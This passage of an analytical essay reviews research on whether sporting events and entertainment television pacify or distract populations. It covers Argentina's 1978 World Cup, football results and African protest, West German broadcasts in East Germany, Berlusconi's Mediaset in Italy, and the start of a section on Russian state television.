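Disappearances nearly doubled between April and May, just before the foreign press arrived, while open killings almost stopped. The rise before the tournament and the fall during it were steepest near the hotels the government had reserved for foreign journalists. During the tournament, a disproportionate share of kidnappings took place while reporters were covering matches.

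During the brief lull of the tournament, the gap between the host cities and the rest of the country returned to roughly its early-March level, but it widened again within weeks of the final. The researchers think the military was targeting opposition networks that might have recovered while the press was there.

Scharpf and colleagues used a list of 266 strikes and other worker protests between 1976 and 1981 to test whether the security forces were simply responding to dissidents who had moved to the host cities. As the tournament approached, protests became more common in other cities relative to the host cities, and accounting for protests did not change the main result.

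The result depends heavily on Buenos Aires. In one version of the analysis, leaving out the capital cuts the main estimates by about half, though they remain statistically significant. In a stricter comparison of similar-sized districts without the capital, one of the two statistical methods no longer gives a significant result. The data also include only cases that reached the truth commission. Still, the pattern appears in most of the tests, and its match with the tournament calendar and the locations of journalists' hotels would be hard to explain by chance.

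In Argentina, the spectacle accompanied violence rather than replacing it. The government had abducted many of its critics before the tournament, so the quiet in June is not evidence that football calmed anyone. Much of the intended audience was also foreign. After the tournament, the West German captain, Berti Vogts, said that order reigned in Argentina and that he "did not see a single political prisoner". Argentina beat the Netherlands 3–1 in the final, but the study measured the conduct of the security forces, so it can't show whether the victory made Argentines more willing to tolerate them.

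There are signs of the same pattern in Qatar. Edwards, Gläßel and Scharpf (2022), in *Why Hosting the World Cup May Have Worsened Human Rights Abuses in Qatar*, note that the country detained and deported activists and protesting migrant workers in the months before the 2022 tournament, but they acknowledge that they have no data on Qatar comparable to the data on Argentina. The question will come up again in 2034, when Saudi Arabia is due to host the World Cup.

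### Football results and protest in Africa

To isolate the effect of football, a researcher needs matches that no government arranged and results that nobody could predict. *Do Politically Irrelevant Events Cause Conflict?* (Kikuta and Uesugi, 2022) uses European club football, which meets both conditions and has hundreds of millions of followers in Africa. Fans tend to support clubs that employ players from their own country. An African president has no influence over whether such a club wins, and the result is unrelated to how well the president governs.

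Kikuta and Uesugi took about 15,100 close games from the 2005–06 to 2018–19 seasons and linked them to 40 African countries through the players' birthplaces. They matched games with similar betting odds, so that a narrow loss and a draw differed mainly by luck. They compared protest in the players' home countries in the three days before and after each game.

A narrow loss, compared with a draw, raised the daily probability of a peaceful demonstration by 0.67 percentage points. Kikuta and Uesugi describe this as a doubling, because the average value of their outcome was 0.60 points. But that outcome is the change from before the game to after it, so doubling it does not mean that the amount of protest doubled. Demonstrations followed within three days in about 10% of their cases, which implies a daily rate of at least 3.3%. The increase is at most a fifth of that rate, which is still large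 for the effect of a match on another continent.

Losses increased protests against central governments the most and had no clear effect on riots or armed battles. They had no effect in African countries other than the player's own, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Wins did not reduce unrest. In the main analysis they also seemed to increase demonstrations, but that result disappeared under a more cautious method.

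Surveys suggest a reason. Kikuta and Uesugi compared people whom interviewers happened to question just before or just after a close game. A narrow loss lowered trust in the country's leader by 23%, but left trust in the opposition, the police and the army almost unchanged. People also rated the economy worse, including its past performance, which a football result cannot change. Kikuta and Uesugi conclude that fans blame politicians for bad luck but treat victories as their own success. The survey evidence is thinner than the protest evidence because its data on losses and draws cover only 27 games in 15 countries.

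Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2017), in *One Team, One Nation*, compared over 28,000 people in 18 African countries who were interviewed shortly before or after a major match played by their national team. After a victory, the share who identified more with their ethnic group than with their country was about a fifth lower, and people trusted members of other ethnic groups more. Defeats had no significant effect.

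They then compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed out, all of which still had a chance going into their last qualifying match. Over the next six months, the countries that qualified had significantly less violent conflict. The effect was strongest where the team had never qualified or had not qualified for a long time.

The studies' findings differ partly because a national team gives people from rival ethnic groups the same victory to celebrate, while a win for Chelsea or Arsenal pleases only that club's fans. The studies also measured different things. Kikuta and Uesugi counted mostly peaceful demonstrations over a few days, whereas Depetris-Chauvin and Durante counted political violence over half a year, when a country that had qualified could look forward to a tournament. A country can have less ethnic violence and just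 as many marches against its government, so a fall in ethnic violence does not mean the public has been pacified.

The two studies largely agree on how victories affect a government's popularity. Kikuta and Uesugi found no clear gain for leaders after club victories, and Depetris-Chauvin and Durante found that national victories raised neither approval of the incumbent nor trust in the ruling party. The national-team result is more relevant to Chun and the Argentine generals, because governments can fund and celebrate a national team in ways they cannot with a foreign club. That result is evidence against the gratitude effect, at least for single matches. Neither study tested the effect of a government giving people a new league, as Chun did.

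## West German television in East Germany

The African football studies measured the effect of single matches and tournaments. Communist East Germany offers evidence on how years of nightly entertainment affect people's view of their government. West Germany's public television stations, ARD and ZDF, had powerful transmitters along the border and in West Berlin, and by the 1980s between 85% and 90% of East Germans regularly watched their programs. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) describes East German television as a drab mixture of propaganda and Soviet films.

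West German television did not reach the far northeast, which was too distant, or much of the southeastern district of Dresden, where hills blocked the signal. East Germans called these areas the "valley of the clueless". They joked that ARD stood for *Außer Rügen und Dresden*, "except Rügen and Dresden", as Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026) recount in *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany*.

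Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used the gap in reception to study the effects of West German television and found that young East Germans who watched it supported their own government more. This contradicted the widespread belief among scholars and policymakers that Western broadcasts had weakened communist rule by carrying uncensored news and showing how much better people lived in the West.

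### The secret survey

The answers came from a survey by the Central Institute for Youth Research, an East German body that advised the authorities on youth policy and for most of its existence could not publish its findings. Between November 1988 and February 1989, its staff questioned 3,564 people in eight of the country's fifteen districts. Most were students, apprentices or young workers, and their average age was 23. Nobody expected the government to fall, though the Berlin Wall opened nine months after the survey ended.

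Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a four-point scale from "fully disagree" (1) to "fully agree" (4): that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and that those in power used their power in line with the respondent's views. About 78% felt attached to the country, but a third disagreed that power was exercised in line with their views.

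The survey also asked how often people watched West German television. Among those who answered, the two groups differed enormously:

| Viewing of West German television | Dresden district | Seven other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5.7% | 66.3% |
| Several times a week | 9.4% | 26.7% |
| Once a week | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Less than once a week | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Never | 67.8% | 1.7% |

### Working the estimate

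Kern and Hainmueller used the district where people lived as an instrumental variable for whether they watched West German television. They counted anyone who watched at all as a viewer. By that definition, 98.3% of respondents in the other districts were viewers, compared with 32.2% in Dresden, a gap of 66.1 percentage points.

Take attachment to East Germany. The published estimate implies that average attachment was about 0.143 points higher in the seven districts with reception than in Dresden. Only about two-thirds of people watched because of where they lived, so the whole difference has to come from them:

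0.143 ÷ 0.661 ≈ 0.22.

Watching therefore raised attachment by about 0.22 points on the four-point scale. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and, in some versions, education and income, Kern and Hainmueller estimated effects of 0.19 to 0.26 points across the three statements.

An effect of 0.2 is equivalent to one viewer in five moving up one answer, say from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". Kern and Hainmueller put the increase at 11% to 15%, but such percentages depend on which number is given to the lowest answer. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the same effects are roughly 7% to 9% of the average answer.

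A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would have missed the effect, because viewers scored only 0.01 points lower on attachment. Kern and Hainmueller argue that people who disliked the government were keener to watch Western channels, and that this self-selection hid the effect of watching.

### Why viewers were more content

Western television could have helped the East German government in at least two ways. It showed unemployment, crime and drug abuse in the West, which might have put viewers off capitalism. Its films, shows and serials might also have made dull evenings more bearable (the escape effect).

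Among the roughly 1,150 respondents who also answered questions about leisure and attachment to West Germany, watching West German television raised satisfaction with leisure opportunities by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Attachment to West Germany fell by 0.17 to 0.19 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Kern and Hainmueller concluded that escape was the main explanation and that fear of capitalism may have contributed. In other surveys, East German viewers asked their own broadcasters for more entertainment and less politics, which is consistent with this conclusion.

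The leisure result is good evidence that people enjoyed the programmes. It is weaker evidence that enjoyment raised their support for the government, because Kern and Hainmueller did not test whether the people who became happier with their leisure were the same people who became more supportive. Their estimate also combines the effects of news and entertainment. In a dissertation on the same gap in reception, Hartmann found that Western reporting on pollution made East Germans more worried about it and affected how likely they were to be active in environmental groups. If the news made some viewers more critical, the entertainment must have calmed people more than the overall figure suggests.

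Crowding out is a less likely explanation, at least in its usual form. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017), in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, cite research showing that people without Western reception spent about as much time watching television as those with it. Western programmes mostly replaced East German ones, and viewers who switched could still watch the news, which was freer on Western channels. The gratitude effect does not fit well either, since the programmes came from a rival state and most viewers could receive them without permission.

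### Applications to leave

Applications to emigrate are better evidence of discontent than survey answers, because people may lie in a survey, while applicants could lose their jobs and passports, and some faced prosecution. If Western television made life in East Germany more tolerable, fewer people should have applied in areas where they could watch it.

In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 7.45 for the eight districts in the survey. This difference alone is suggestive at best, since East Berlin had excellent reception and still had 11.8 applications per 1,000, while rural Schwerin had 2.4. The four districts with the highest rates contained the country's four largest cities, so city life may explain much of the pattern.

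Kern and Hainmueller compared counties within the Dresden district, where the postal authorities had mapped reception of West German television county by county. Of the 16 counties in the analysis, three had full reception, six had partial reception and seven had none. In every year from 1985 to 1988, exit visa application rates were highest in the counties with no reception and lowest in those with full reception. Over the four years, counties without reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in the others.

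This gradient is harder to attribute to other differences between the counties, because they shared a district administration and lay close together. Sixteen counties is still a very small sample, though, and the figures are consistent with both explanations for the survey result. People who had never seen West German reports on unemployment might have applied to leave because they thought too highly of the West.

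### What officials believed

The East German government opposed West German television at first and did not intend it to pacify anyone. According to Dittmar's *Television and Politics in the Former East Germany*, its leaders accused the Western stations of ideological influence and wanted to prevent it by all means. After the Wall went up in 1961, communist youth squads tore down hundreds of antennas that pointed west. These campaigns were so unpopular that the authorities soon stopped them, and in the 1970s they came to tolerate viewing. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka note that East German television also tried to compete, moving towards entertainment and sport in December 1982 to avoid losing more viewers.

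By the mid-1980s, the pressure on the authorities came from people who could not watch West German television. Residents of areas with poor reception complained, pooled their money for large shared antennas, and put up satellite dishes smuggled in from West Germany or Hungary. When the postal authorities fined the owners and made them take the dishes down, the owners put them back up. In the town of Marienberg, an order to remove a dish that served 4,000 households set off massive protests.

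In a document that Kern and Hainmueller found in the archives, the mayor and local party officials of Weissenberg, another town with an illegal dish, pleaded to keep it. They wrote that residents were "much more content" since Western television had arrived, that their attitude to the government had become "more positive", and that everyone who had applied to emigrate had withdrawn the application. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes. It apparently also considered building relay stations to carry the West German signal to Dresden.

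Kern and Hainmueller take this as proof that the leadership had come to see Western television as a stabilising force. The documents fit that view but don't quite establish it. The officials in Weissenberg wanted to keep their dish and had every reason to stress its benefits. When the postal authorities reported to the Politburo in March 1988, they emphasised instead that fines no longer worked and that the ban itself was becoming a political issue. The Politburo probably allowed Western television both because it expected the programmes to calm people and because it feared anger over a ban.

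### Doubts about the comparison

Almost everyone without reception in the main survey lived in the district of Dresden, so anything else unusual about Dresden could have distorted the result. Kern and Hainmueller compared the eight districts on 24 social and economic measures, from housing space to divorce, and on the 1946 election results, and Dresden did not stand out. People could not easily have moved for better reception, since the average East German moved to another county once every 64 years.

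Kern and Hainmueller also repeated the analysis with a 1984 survey that included 167 people in Greifswald, a small university town near the Baltic. Most of the town also lacked Western television, and replacing Dresden's residents with Greifswald's again gave a positive effect. This is their best answer to the objection, because whatever was peculiar to Dresden is unlikely to have been true of Greifswald, though the Greifswald sample was small.

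Treating any viewing as exposure puts someone who watched a few times a year in the same category as someone who watched every night. This matters most in Dresden, where nearly half of the viewers watched less than once a week. Kern and Hainmueller report much the same results when they count these occasional viewers as unexposed. The arithmetic agrees. On that definition, 94.6% of people watched in the other districts and 17.4% in Dresden, so the estimate for attachment becomes

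0.143 ÷ 0.772 ≈ 0.19,

which is slightly smaller than before.

Respondents may also have hidden their real opinions. The institute's staff handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as a lecture class, and collected them in a sealed urn so that people could see that nobody could trace their answers. Kern and Hainmueller add that if people in Dresden and elsewhere exaggerated their loyalty equally, the measured level of support would be wrong but the difference between them would still be right. The result would be biased only if people in areas with reception exaggerated more, which the county figures on emigration make less likely.

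People in Dresden knew what they were missing, which makes Kern and Hainmueller's result harder to interpret. A calculation from the published figures suggests that Dresden respondents who never watched Western television felt about as attached to East Germany as people elsewhere. The third who managed to watch were roughly 0.4 points less attached, and they account for most of the gap between Dresden and the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller's method assumes that equally disaffected people also lived in the other districts, among a larger number of contented viewers, which may be true. But if struggling with a bad signal made keen viewers in Dresden resentful, part of the measured effect comes from their anger at being left out rather than from the calming influence of the programmes. People in Dresden might have been less dissatisfied if nobody in East Germany had received Western television.

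The survey also covered only young people. Emigration figures include older adults, but no survey from the period represents the whole population.

### The protests of 1989

In the autumn of 1989, hundreds of thousands of East Germans took to the streets, and the government collapsed. Any effect Western television had on the government's popularity was not enough to prevent this. Some of the largest early demonstrations took place in Leipzig, where about 95% of the young people in the survey watched Western television.

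*Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kern, 2011) matched East German counties without Western television to similar counties with it and found no difference in how fast or how far protest spread. In a survey of college students, those who had watched Western television were no more likely to have joined the protests. Many observers had thought that Western television spread the revolt. West German news showed the crisis to East German viewers, while East German media at first ignored the protests and then blamed them on a few "antisocial thugs", as the political scientist Holger Kern put it in aVpassage quoted by The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

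Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern repeated the test with better data and summarised their work in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They calculated signal strength from the terrain and transmitter positions, and drew their data on 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990 largely from police and secret police records. After adjusting for more than 20 differences between counties, they again found no effect.

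These researchers were testing whether Western television encouraged protest, but their results bear equally on the claim that it pacified people. If more contented viewers had been less willing to march, counties with reception should have had fewer protests, and they did not. Viewers' greater attachment to East Germany in the winter of 1988–89 had no visible effect on the protests a few months later.

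Western news and Western entertainment could have had opposite effects on protest that cancelled out. Suppose that in a county without Western television, 40% of people notice a grievance and 30% of those people would act on it, so 12% protest. If Western news raises the share who notice to 50% and Western entertainment lowers the share of those willing to act to 24%, the share who protest is still 12%. The protest studies would show the same result if television had no effect.

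There is some evidence that the news had an effect that year. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), by Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula in the *American Journal of Political Science*, combines 17,551 ratings of East German state media, from weekly surveys, with a daily record of what West German news reported. When state news left out or falsified major events, people who could check it against Western television strongly disapproved of the coverage. The ratings concern the state media and not the government as a whole, but they show that the channels people watched for entertainment could also expose a lie. Viewers who had paid little attention to political news in quiet years could turn to it in a crisis.

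Western television may also have helped to open the Berlin Wall. According to *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019), West German news announced on the evening of 9 November 1989 that the gates were "wide open" when they were not. East Berliners who saw the reports went to the checkpoints and demanded to cross, and guards without clear orders eventually let them through. A comparison of counties could not detect this effect, because the Wall opened for the whole country at once.

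### After reunification

West German channels reached all of eastern Germany from 1990, but researchers have since used the earlier gap in reception to look for lasting effects, including on what people wanted to buy. Bursztyn and Cantoni found that in the early 1990s, former viewers of Western television spent no more in total than other East Germans, but more on the kinds of goods they had seen advertised. They spent about 1.5% more on a category for each extra minute of daily advertising it had received in the 1980s. The difference had disappeared by 1998.

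Western television showed East Germans years of advertisements for things they could not buy. Friehe and colleagues cite research by Walter Hyll and Lutz Schneider showing that it raised viewers' material aspirations while the Wall still stood. If Kern and Hainmueller are right, these viewers were also more content with East Germany, even though it failed to provide what they wanted.

Voting is a better test of whether Western television had created real loyalty to the East German government. Friehe and colleagues studied elections in 426 towns and municipalities in Saxony, the state that contains Dresden. In 1990 and 1994, far-left parties, including the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, won a smaller share of the vote where people had been able to watch Western television. Far-right parties also did worse there throughout the 1990s, and turnout tended to be higher. If the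 programmes had converted viewers to communism, the PDS should have done better in these places. The result fits the escape effect much better, since people who put up with a government because their evenings are pleasant have no reason to vote for its successor.

The newest studies measure outcomes that have little to do with mood. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka found more murders, attempted murders and arson attacks against foreigners in the early 1990s in counties that had lacked Western television. Bernini and Hartmann, in *The Effect of West German Television on Smoking and Health*, found that exposure made women 10.7 percentage points more likely to smoke and had no measurable effect on men. Each result is plausible, but together they make it harder to attribute the change in political attitudes to entertainment alone, because the broadcasts evidently also carried ideas about foreigners,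 women and consumer goods. All these studies compare the same two corners of East Germany with the rest, so a hidden difference between these areas would affect all the results.

In *Mixed Signals from the West*, a 2026 conference poster, Hartmann and Andrea Bernini report that people who had grown up with Western television had 0.41 fewer years of schooling and less interest in politics, which suggests a loss of civic skill. People who had finished their education before the broadcasts began showed no such effect on schooling. Hartmann and Bernini found no sign that viewers had changed their leisure preferences or seen less state propaganda. They argue that East German schools demanded socialist conformity, and that young people who watched Western programmes saw less point in staying in school.

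That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kern and Hainmueller's finding, from a survey that Hartmann and Bernini also use, that viewers were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism. Lower interest in politics also seems inconsistent with the higher turnout in Saxony. Part of the answer may be that leaving school early was a way to avoid the East German state, whereas voting in the 1990s meant taking part in a new state that viewers had watched on television for years.

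## Commercial television and the rise of Berlusconi in Italy

West German television carried both news and entertainment, so researchers could not fully separate their effects. Italy in the early 1980s offers a cleaner test of the effects of entertainment. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a private network, later called Mediaset, that showed almost nothing but entertainment and reached some towns years before others. In 1994 he ran for office for the first time and became prime minister.

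Italy was a democracy, and Berlusconi had no evident plan to pacify anyone. He and several associates have said that he did not think of entering politics until 1992 or 1993, about a decade after the first programmes. In Mediatrends' *Is there still life in Italy's strange TV?*, Alberto Mingardi of the Bruno Leoni Institute argues that Berlusconi chose entertainment because he needed large audiences to sell advertising. Any political effect was therefore a by-product, which makes Italy a good place to study the effects of entertainment separately from the intentions of rulers.

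### How one owner came to hold three national channels

The state broadcaster, RAI, had a monopoly until 1976, when the Constitutional Court allowed private stations to broadcast locally. *Voting Alone?* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2013) describes how business groups got around the local limit by having formally independent stations show the same programmes at the same time. Berlusconi launched Canale 5 in this way in 1980. A year later the court confirmed that private companies could not broadcast nationally. His more cautious rivals began to sell, and he bought Italia 1 in 1982 and Rete 4 in 1984.

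In October 1984, judicial authorities in Turin, Rome and Pescara ordered Silvio Berlusconi's transmitters off the air. Within days the government of Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader and Berlusconi's political patron, issued an emergency decree that lifted the restrictions. Parliament rejected the decree at first, but Craxi's government reissued it until it passed. By 1987 Berlusconi's three channels had 44.7% of the national audience, against 48.3% for RAI.

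Italian law approved this concentration after the fact and did little to limit it. Noam (1987), in *Broadcasting In Italy*, called the political system "unwilling and unable" to respond to the changes in broadcasting. A 1990 law largely confirmed the existing arrangement and made it harder for new competitors to get licences. Berlusconi was still only a businessman when Parliament passed it, but he had served as prime minister by 1995, when voters rejected referendum proposals to cut back his television holdings. Mingardi recalls that supporters of the proposals had said beforehand that if they lost, it would be because Berlusconi could use his own channels against them.

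### How researchers isolated the effect of the signal

Because of the legal uncertainty before the decree, Berlusconi mostly used transmitters that he had taken over from local stations, and in 1985 these gave about half the population a good signal. Coverage rose to 87% in 1987 and 98% by the end of 1990. This gradual expansion allowed Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, to compare towns that had a good signal by 1985 with towns that got one later.

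According to newspaper listings from 1983 to 1987, light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, with almost no news or educational programmes. RAI gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to education. Mediaset had no newscasts until 1991, when nearly everyone could already receive its channels. People who had access to Mediaset earlier than others were therefore exposed to more of its entertainment, but not to more of its newscasts.

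A simple comparison of towns would still mislead, because stations put their transmitters near cities, and city people may vote differently. Durante and colleagues used engineering software to calculate two figures for each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities: the strength of the actual signal, and the strength it would have had with no hills in the way. Their model was

vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal without hills + local characteristics.

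The second term accounts for the position and power of the transmitters, so β measures the effect of hills that happened to stand between a town and a transmitter. The researchers also compared only towns in the same electoral district and commuting area, and adjusted for terrain, income and education.

Signal quality was unrelated to how towns had voted in 1976, 1979 and 1983, which suggests that towns that received Mediaset early were not already leaning towards a politician like Berlusconi. Nobody recorded who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so the estimates describe the effect of living where the signal was good. The effect on actual viewers should be larger.

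### The effect on votes

A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength is roughly the difference between no usable picture and a good one, judging by reception data from Indonesia. Before any adjustments, an increase of that size was associated with a 2.85 percentage point higher vote share for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, in 1994. Comparing nearby towns and adjusting for their characteristics reduced this to 0.85 points, so most of the raw gap came from other differences between places.

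The adjusted result is stable across different groups of towns. It was 0.88 points among towns with fewer than 10,000 people, which were too small for any broadcaster to target, and between 0.58 and 0.83 points among neighbouring towns on either side of the threshold for good reception.

This estimate captures only a head start, because the other towns soon got Mediaset too. Durante and colleagues calculated that the early towns had about seven years of exposure by 1990 and the late ones about four. If each year of exposure mattered equally, one year was worth

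0.85 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.28 points,

and the national average of five and a half years was worth

0.28 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 points.

The assumption of equal yearly effects is a strong one, as the researchers acknowledge.

This effect is small but not trivial. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in American towns where Fox News, an openly political channel, became available. Durante and colleagues estimate that without the entertainment television of the 1980s, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 seats that the two main coalitions contested in 1994. That figure assumes that every vote Forza Italia lost would have gone to its largest rival.

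The effect lasted for five elections:

| Election | Forza Italia | Five Star Movement | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.85 | – | +0.34 |
| 1996 | +0.71 | – | +0.49 |
| 2001 | +0.83 | – | +0.37 |
| 2006 | +0.95 | – | +0.26 |
| 2008 | +1.02 | – | +0.21 |
| 2013 | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.51 |

The figures are percentage points for each standard deviation of signal in 1985. The estimates for Forza Italia are statistically significant until 2008. In 2013 the effect disappeared, and the same towns gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. Turnout was never lower in the early towns, and the difference is statistically significant only in 2013, when turnout there was higher.

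### Viewers under ten and over fifty-five

In national election surveys, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the probability of later voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under ten in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. The effect was not statistically significant for the ages in between.

Durante and colleagues point out that these were the heaviest viewers, but viewing time cannot be the whole explanation. People aged 10 to 24 watched an average of 3.06 hours of television a day in 1983, slightly more than the 2.96 hours watched by those over 55, yet the younger group's votes did not change.

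The two groups seem to have responded for different reasons. The older viewers became attached to the network, and when it introduced newscasts in 1991, which favoured Berlusconi, they were about 17 points more likely to watch them. In the 2013 version of their paper, Durante and colleagues had reported that early viewers were no more likely than others to watch Mediaset news, but when they later separated the age groups, they found that the oldest viewers were. Entertainment may therefore have changed these viewers' votes only indirectly, by leading them to watch partisan news. Research by Guglielmo Barone and others also suggests that this news mattered. In the Piedmont region, Berlusconi's coalition lost support in provinces where digital television arrived before a local election and gave viewers more channels.

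Partisan news is a much less likely explanation for the younger group. People who were children in towns that received the signal early were not significantly more likely to watch Mediaset's newscasts as adults, and the newscasts reached both these towns and those that received the signal later.

The age groups also help to explain why the effect lasted so long. Durante and colleagues report each group's share of the electorate, and multiplying the shares by the effects gives the contribution of each:

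| Election | 55 or older in 1985 | Under ten in 1985 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20.8% × 9.8 = 2.0 | 2.9% × 7.8 = 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 2006 | 8.2% × 9.8 = 0.8 | 14.1% × 7.8 = 1.1 | 1.9 |

These totals are two to three times the estimates from election results, so the proportions are more reliable than the levels. The proportions imply that about nine-tenths of the effect in 1994 came from older people, most likely because of slanted news. Most of the children who grew up with Mediaset were still too young to vote, but they reached voting age and replaced the older viewers as they died. If childhood television damaged civic skills, it contributed little to Berlusconi's first victory and much more to his later results.

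### Skills and civic engagement

Durante and colleagues found signs in several datasets that people who lived as children in places with a strong early signal from Berlusconi's channels had weaker civic skills.

In 2012 the OECD tested the numeracy and literacy of 4,598 Italian adults. Among those who were under ten in 1985, each standard deviation increase in signal strength lowered numeracy by about 17 points, from an average of 253, and literacy by about 13 points, though the literacy estimate is less certain. There was no significant effect among people who were older in 1985.

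Military records cover far more people and show a smaller effect. Among 1.36 million conscripts born between 1973 and 1978, a stronger signal lowered the average score on a seven-point intelligence scale by 0.02 to 0.05 points. The effect was larger at the bottom of the scale. About 2.4% of conscripts scored too low to serve, and a stronger signal raised that share by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. These results make it likely that television did some harm to children's skills, but they also suggest that the estimate from the OECD sample may be too high.

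The civic effects were larger. People who grew up in areas with a stronger signal were 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and about 10 points less likely to belong to an association such as a party, union or cooperative. These differences are big, given that only about 36% of all respondents were interested in politics or belonged to an association. Similarly, census data show that the number of voluntary associations rose across Italy after 1981, but about a sixth more slowly for each standard deviation increase in signal strength.

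### Simple language and populist parties

Durante and colleagues think these losses made people more receptive to politicians who speak simply. They compared 34 party manifestos and 43 television appearances by leading politicians. Forza Italia's manifestos had shorter words and sentences than its rivals', and Berlusconi used more everyday vocabulary on air. In 2013 Grillo's language most resembled Berlusconi's, and Grillo's party was the other party that gained votes in the towns that received Mediaset early.

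Grillo's party had little in common with Forza Italia on policy, and Grillo fiercely criticized Berlusconi. Early viewers were no more opposed than others to abortion or same-sex couples' rights, but they were 6 points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote. This suggests that Mediaset made people more open to populism, which sets ordinary people against a political elite, without making them more right-wing.

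But Berlusconi's allies, including the Northern League, a separatist party with a populist style, received no measurable benefit as a group. The researchers counted these allies together, so a gain for the League could be hidden in the total.

The link between skills and votes is also indirect. The test scores and the voting data come from different people, so nobody has shown that those whose skills suffered were the ones who voted for Berlusconi. Durante and colleagues did show that the parties that gained from Mediaset generally did worse in towns with more educated people and more associations. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they also found a larger effect among less educated voters.

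The gratitude effect has less support. Early viewers were no more likely than others to have heard of Berlusconi in 1994, and they did not rate him significantly higher overall. They were no keener on AC Milan, the football club he owned. In a 1993 poll, 13% of respondents named him among the people who had done most for Italy, and this share did not vary significantly with signal strength. But the poll had only 519 respondents, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

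### Television and civic life in other countries

Researchers had blamed television for civic decline long before the Italian study. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the American political scientist Robert Putnam named it as one cause of falling participation in clubs and public life, and blamed entertainment more than news. Gentzkow (2006) tested a related claim in *Television and Voter Turnout* by comparing parts of the United States that got television at different times. He estimated that television caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. Where it arrived, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics.

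How much television crowded out political news depended on what it replaced. In the United States, it replaced newspapers and radio, which had covered more politics. Italians already had television when Mediaset arrived, so a new channel changed their habits less than a first set had changed Americans' habits. That may be why turnout was no lower in the towns that received Mediaset early than in the others.

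Benjamin Olken's 2009 study of Indonesian villages used differences in reception caused by mountains to isolate the effect of television, a method Durante and colleagues later adapted. Villagers with better reception took part in fewer social activities and trusted others less. Yet Olken found no sign that village government was worse, as measured by discussion at public meetings and corruption in a road project.

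Television's effect on children's skills also seems to depend on the programmes. In Norway, Øystein Hernæs and colleagues found that children with access to entertainment television later did worse on military entry tests and completed less schooling. But Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that television slightly raised American children's test scores in the 1950s. Television may harm children's skills when it replaces reading or educational programmes, but it may help children learn in homes with few books.

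### Whether the voters became passive

Italy provides the best evidence so far for loss of civic skill, but weak evidence for pacification. Early viewers voted at least as often as other Italians, and they chose parties that promised to overturn the existing order. Berlusconi ran in 1994 as an outsider against professional politicians, and the Five Star Movement ran in 2013 against the whole political establishment.

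Election results may not show the full effect, because voting takes little organisation. Protests and strikes depend much more on unions, parties and other associations, which people who grew up with Mediaset were less likely to join. Some of them may have been angry enough to vote against the political class but lacked the contacts to organise protests or strikes. Durante and colleagues did not measure protest, so the Italian data cannot show whether this happened.

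It is also unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. In Good Authority's *Junk television promoted populist politics long before Fox News and Trump*, Tesei warned that Italy in the 1980s was very different from today's democracies, where phones and social media have taken over much of television's role. Italian children in 1985 watched the same few channels as their neighbours, unlike users of today's personalised short-video feeds.

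## State television and blocked platforms in Russia

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and then took control of broadcasters that had depended on rich businessmen (Gehlbach, Lokot and Shirikov, 2022). Silvio Berlusconi, by contrast, built his entertainment channels long before he ran for office. The Russian channels at first offered mostly light entertainment, then mixed it with politics, and in 2022 dropped much of the entertainment. The government has also blocked or slowed many of the online platforms that Russians use for fun.

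### Owners and schedules

The most important channels have been Rossiya 1, Channel One and NTV. *Телевидение в России в 2022–2023 году* (Vartanova, Vyrkovsky et al., 2023), an industry report on Russian television, lists their owners. The state owns all of Rossiya 1. State bodies held 51% of Channel One in 2023, and private companies held the rest. NTV belongs to Gazprom-Media, a holding company linked to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas producer.

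In *Broadcasting Agitainment*, Tolz and Teper (2018) studied the output of Channel One and Rossiya 1 from 2010 onwards. They write that before 2012, popular films, celebrity gossip, sport and fortune-tellers dominated the schedule, except during elections and international crises. The news portrayed the government as successful and implied that political activism was unnecessary.

### Agitainment

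Large protests broke out in late 2011, when living standards were no longer rising as the government had promised. Tolz and Teper argue that silence about politics no longer served the Kremlin, which now had to compete with its critics over what people talked about. They call the new approach "agitainment" because it presented heavily ideological political coverage in entertainment formats, designed to appeal to viewers with little interest in politics and even to sceptics.

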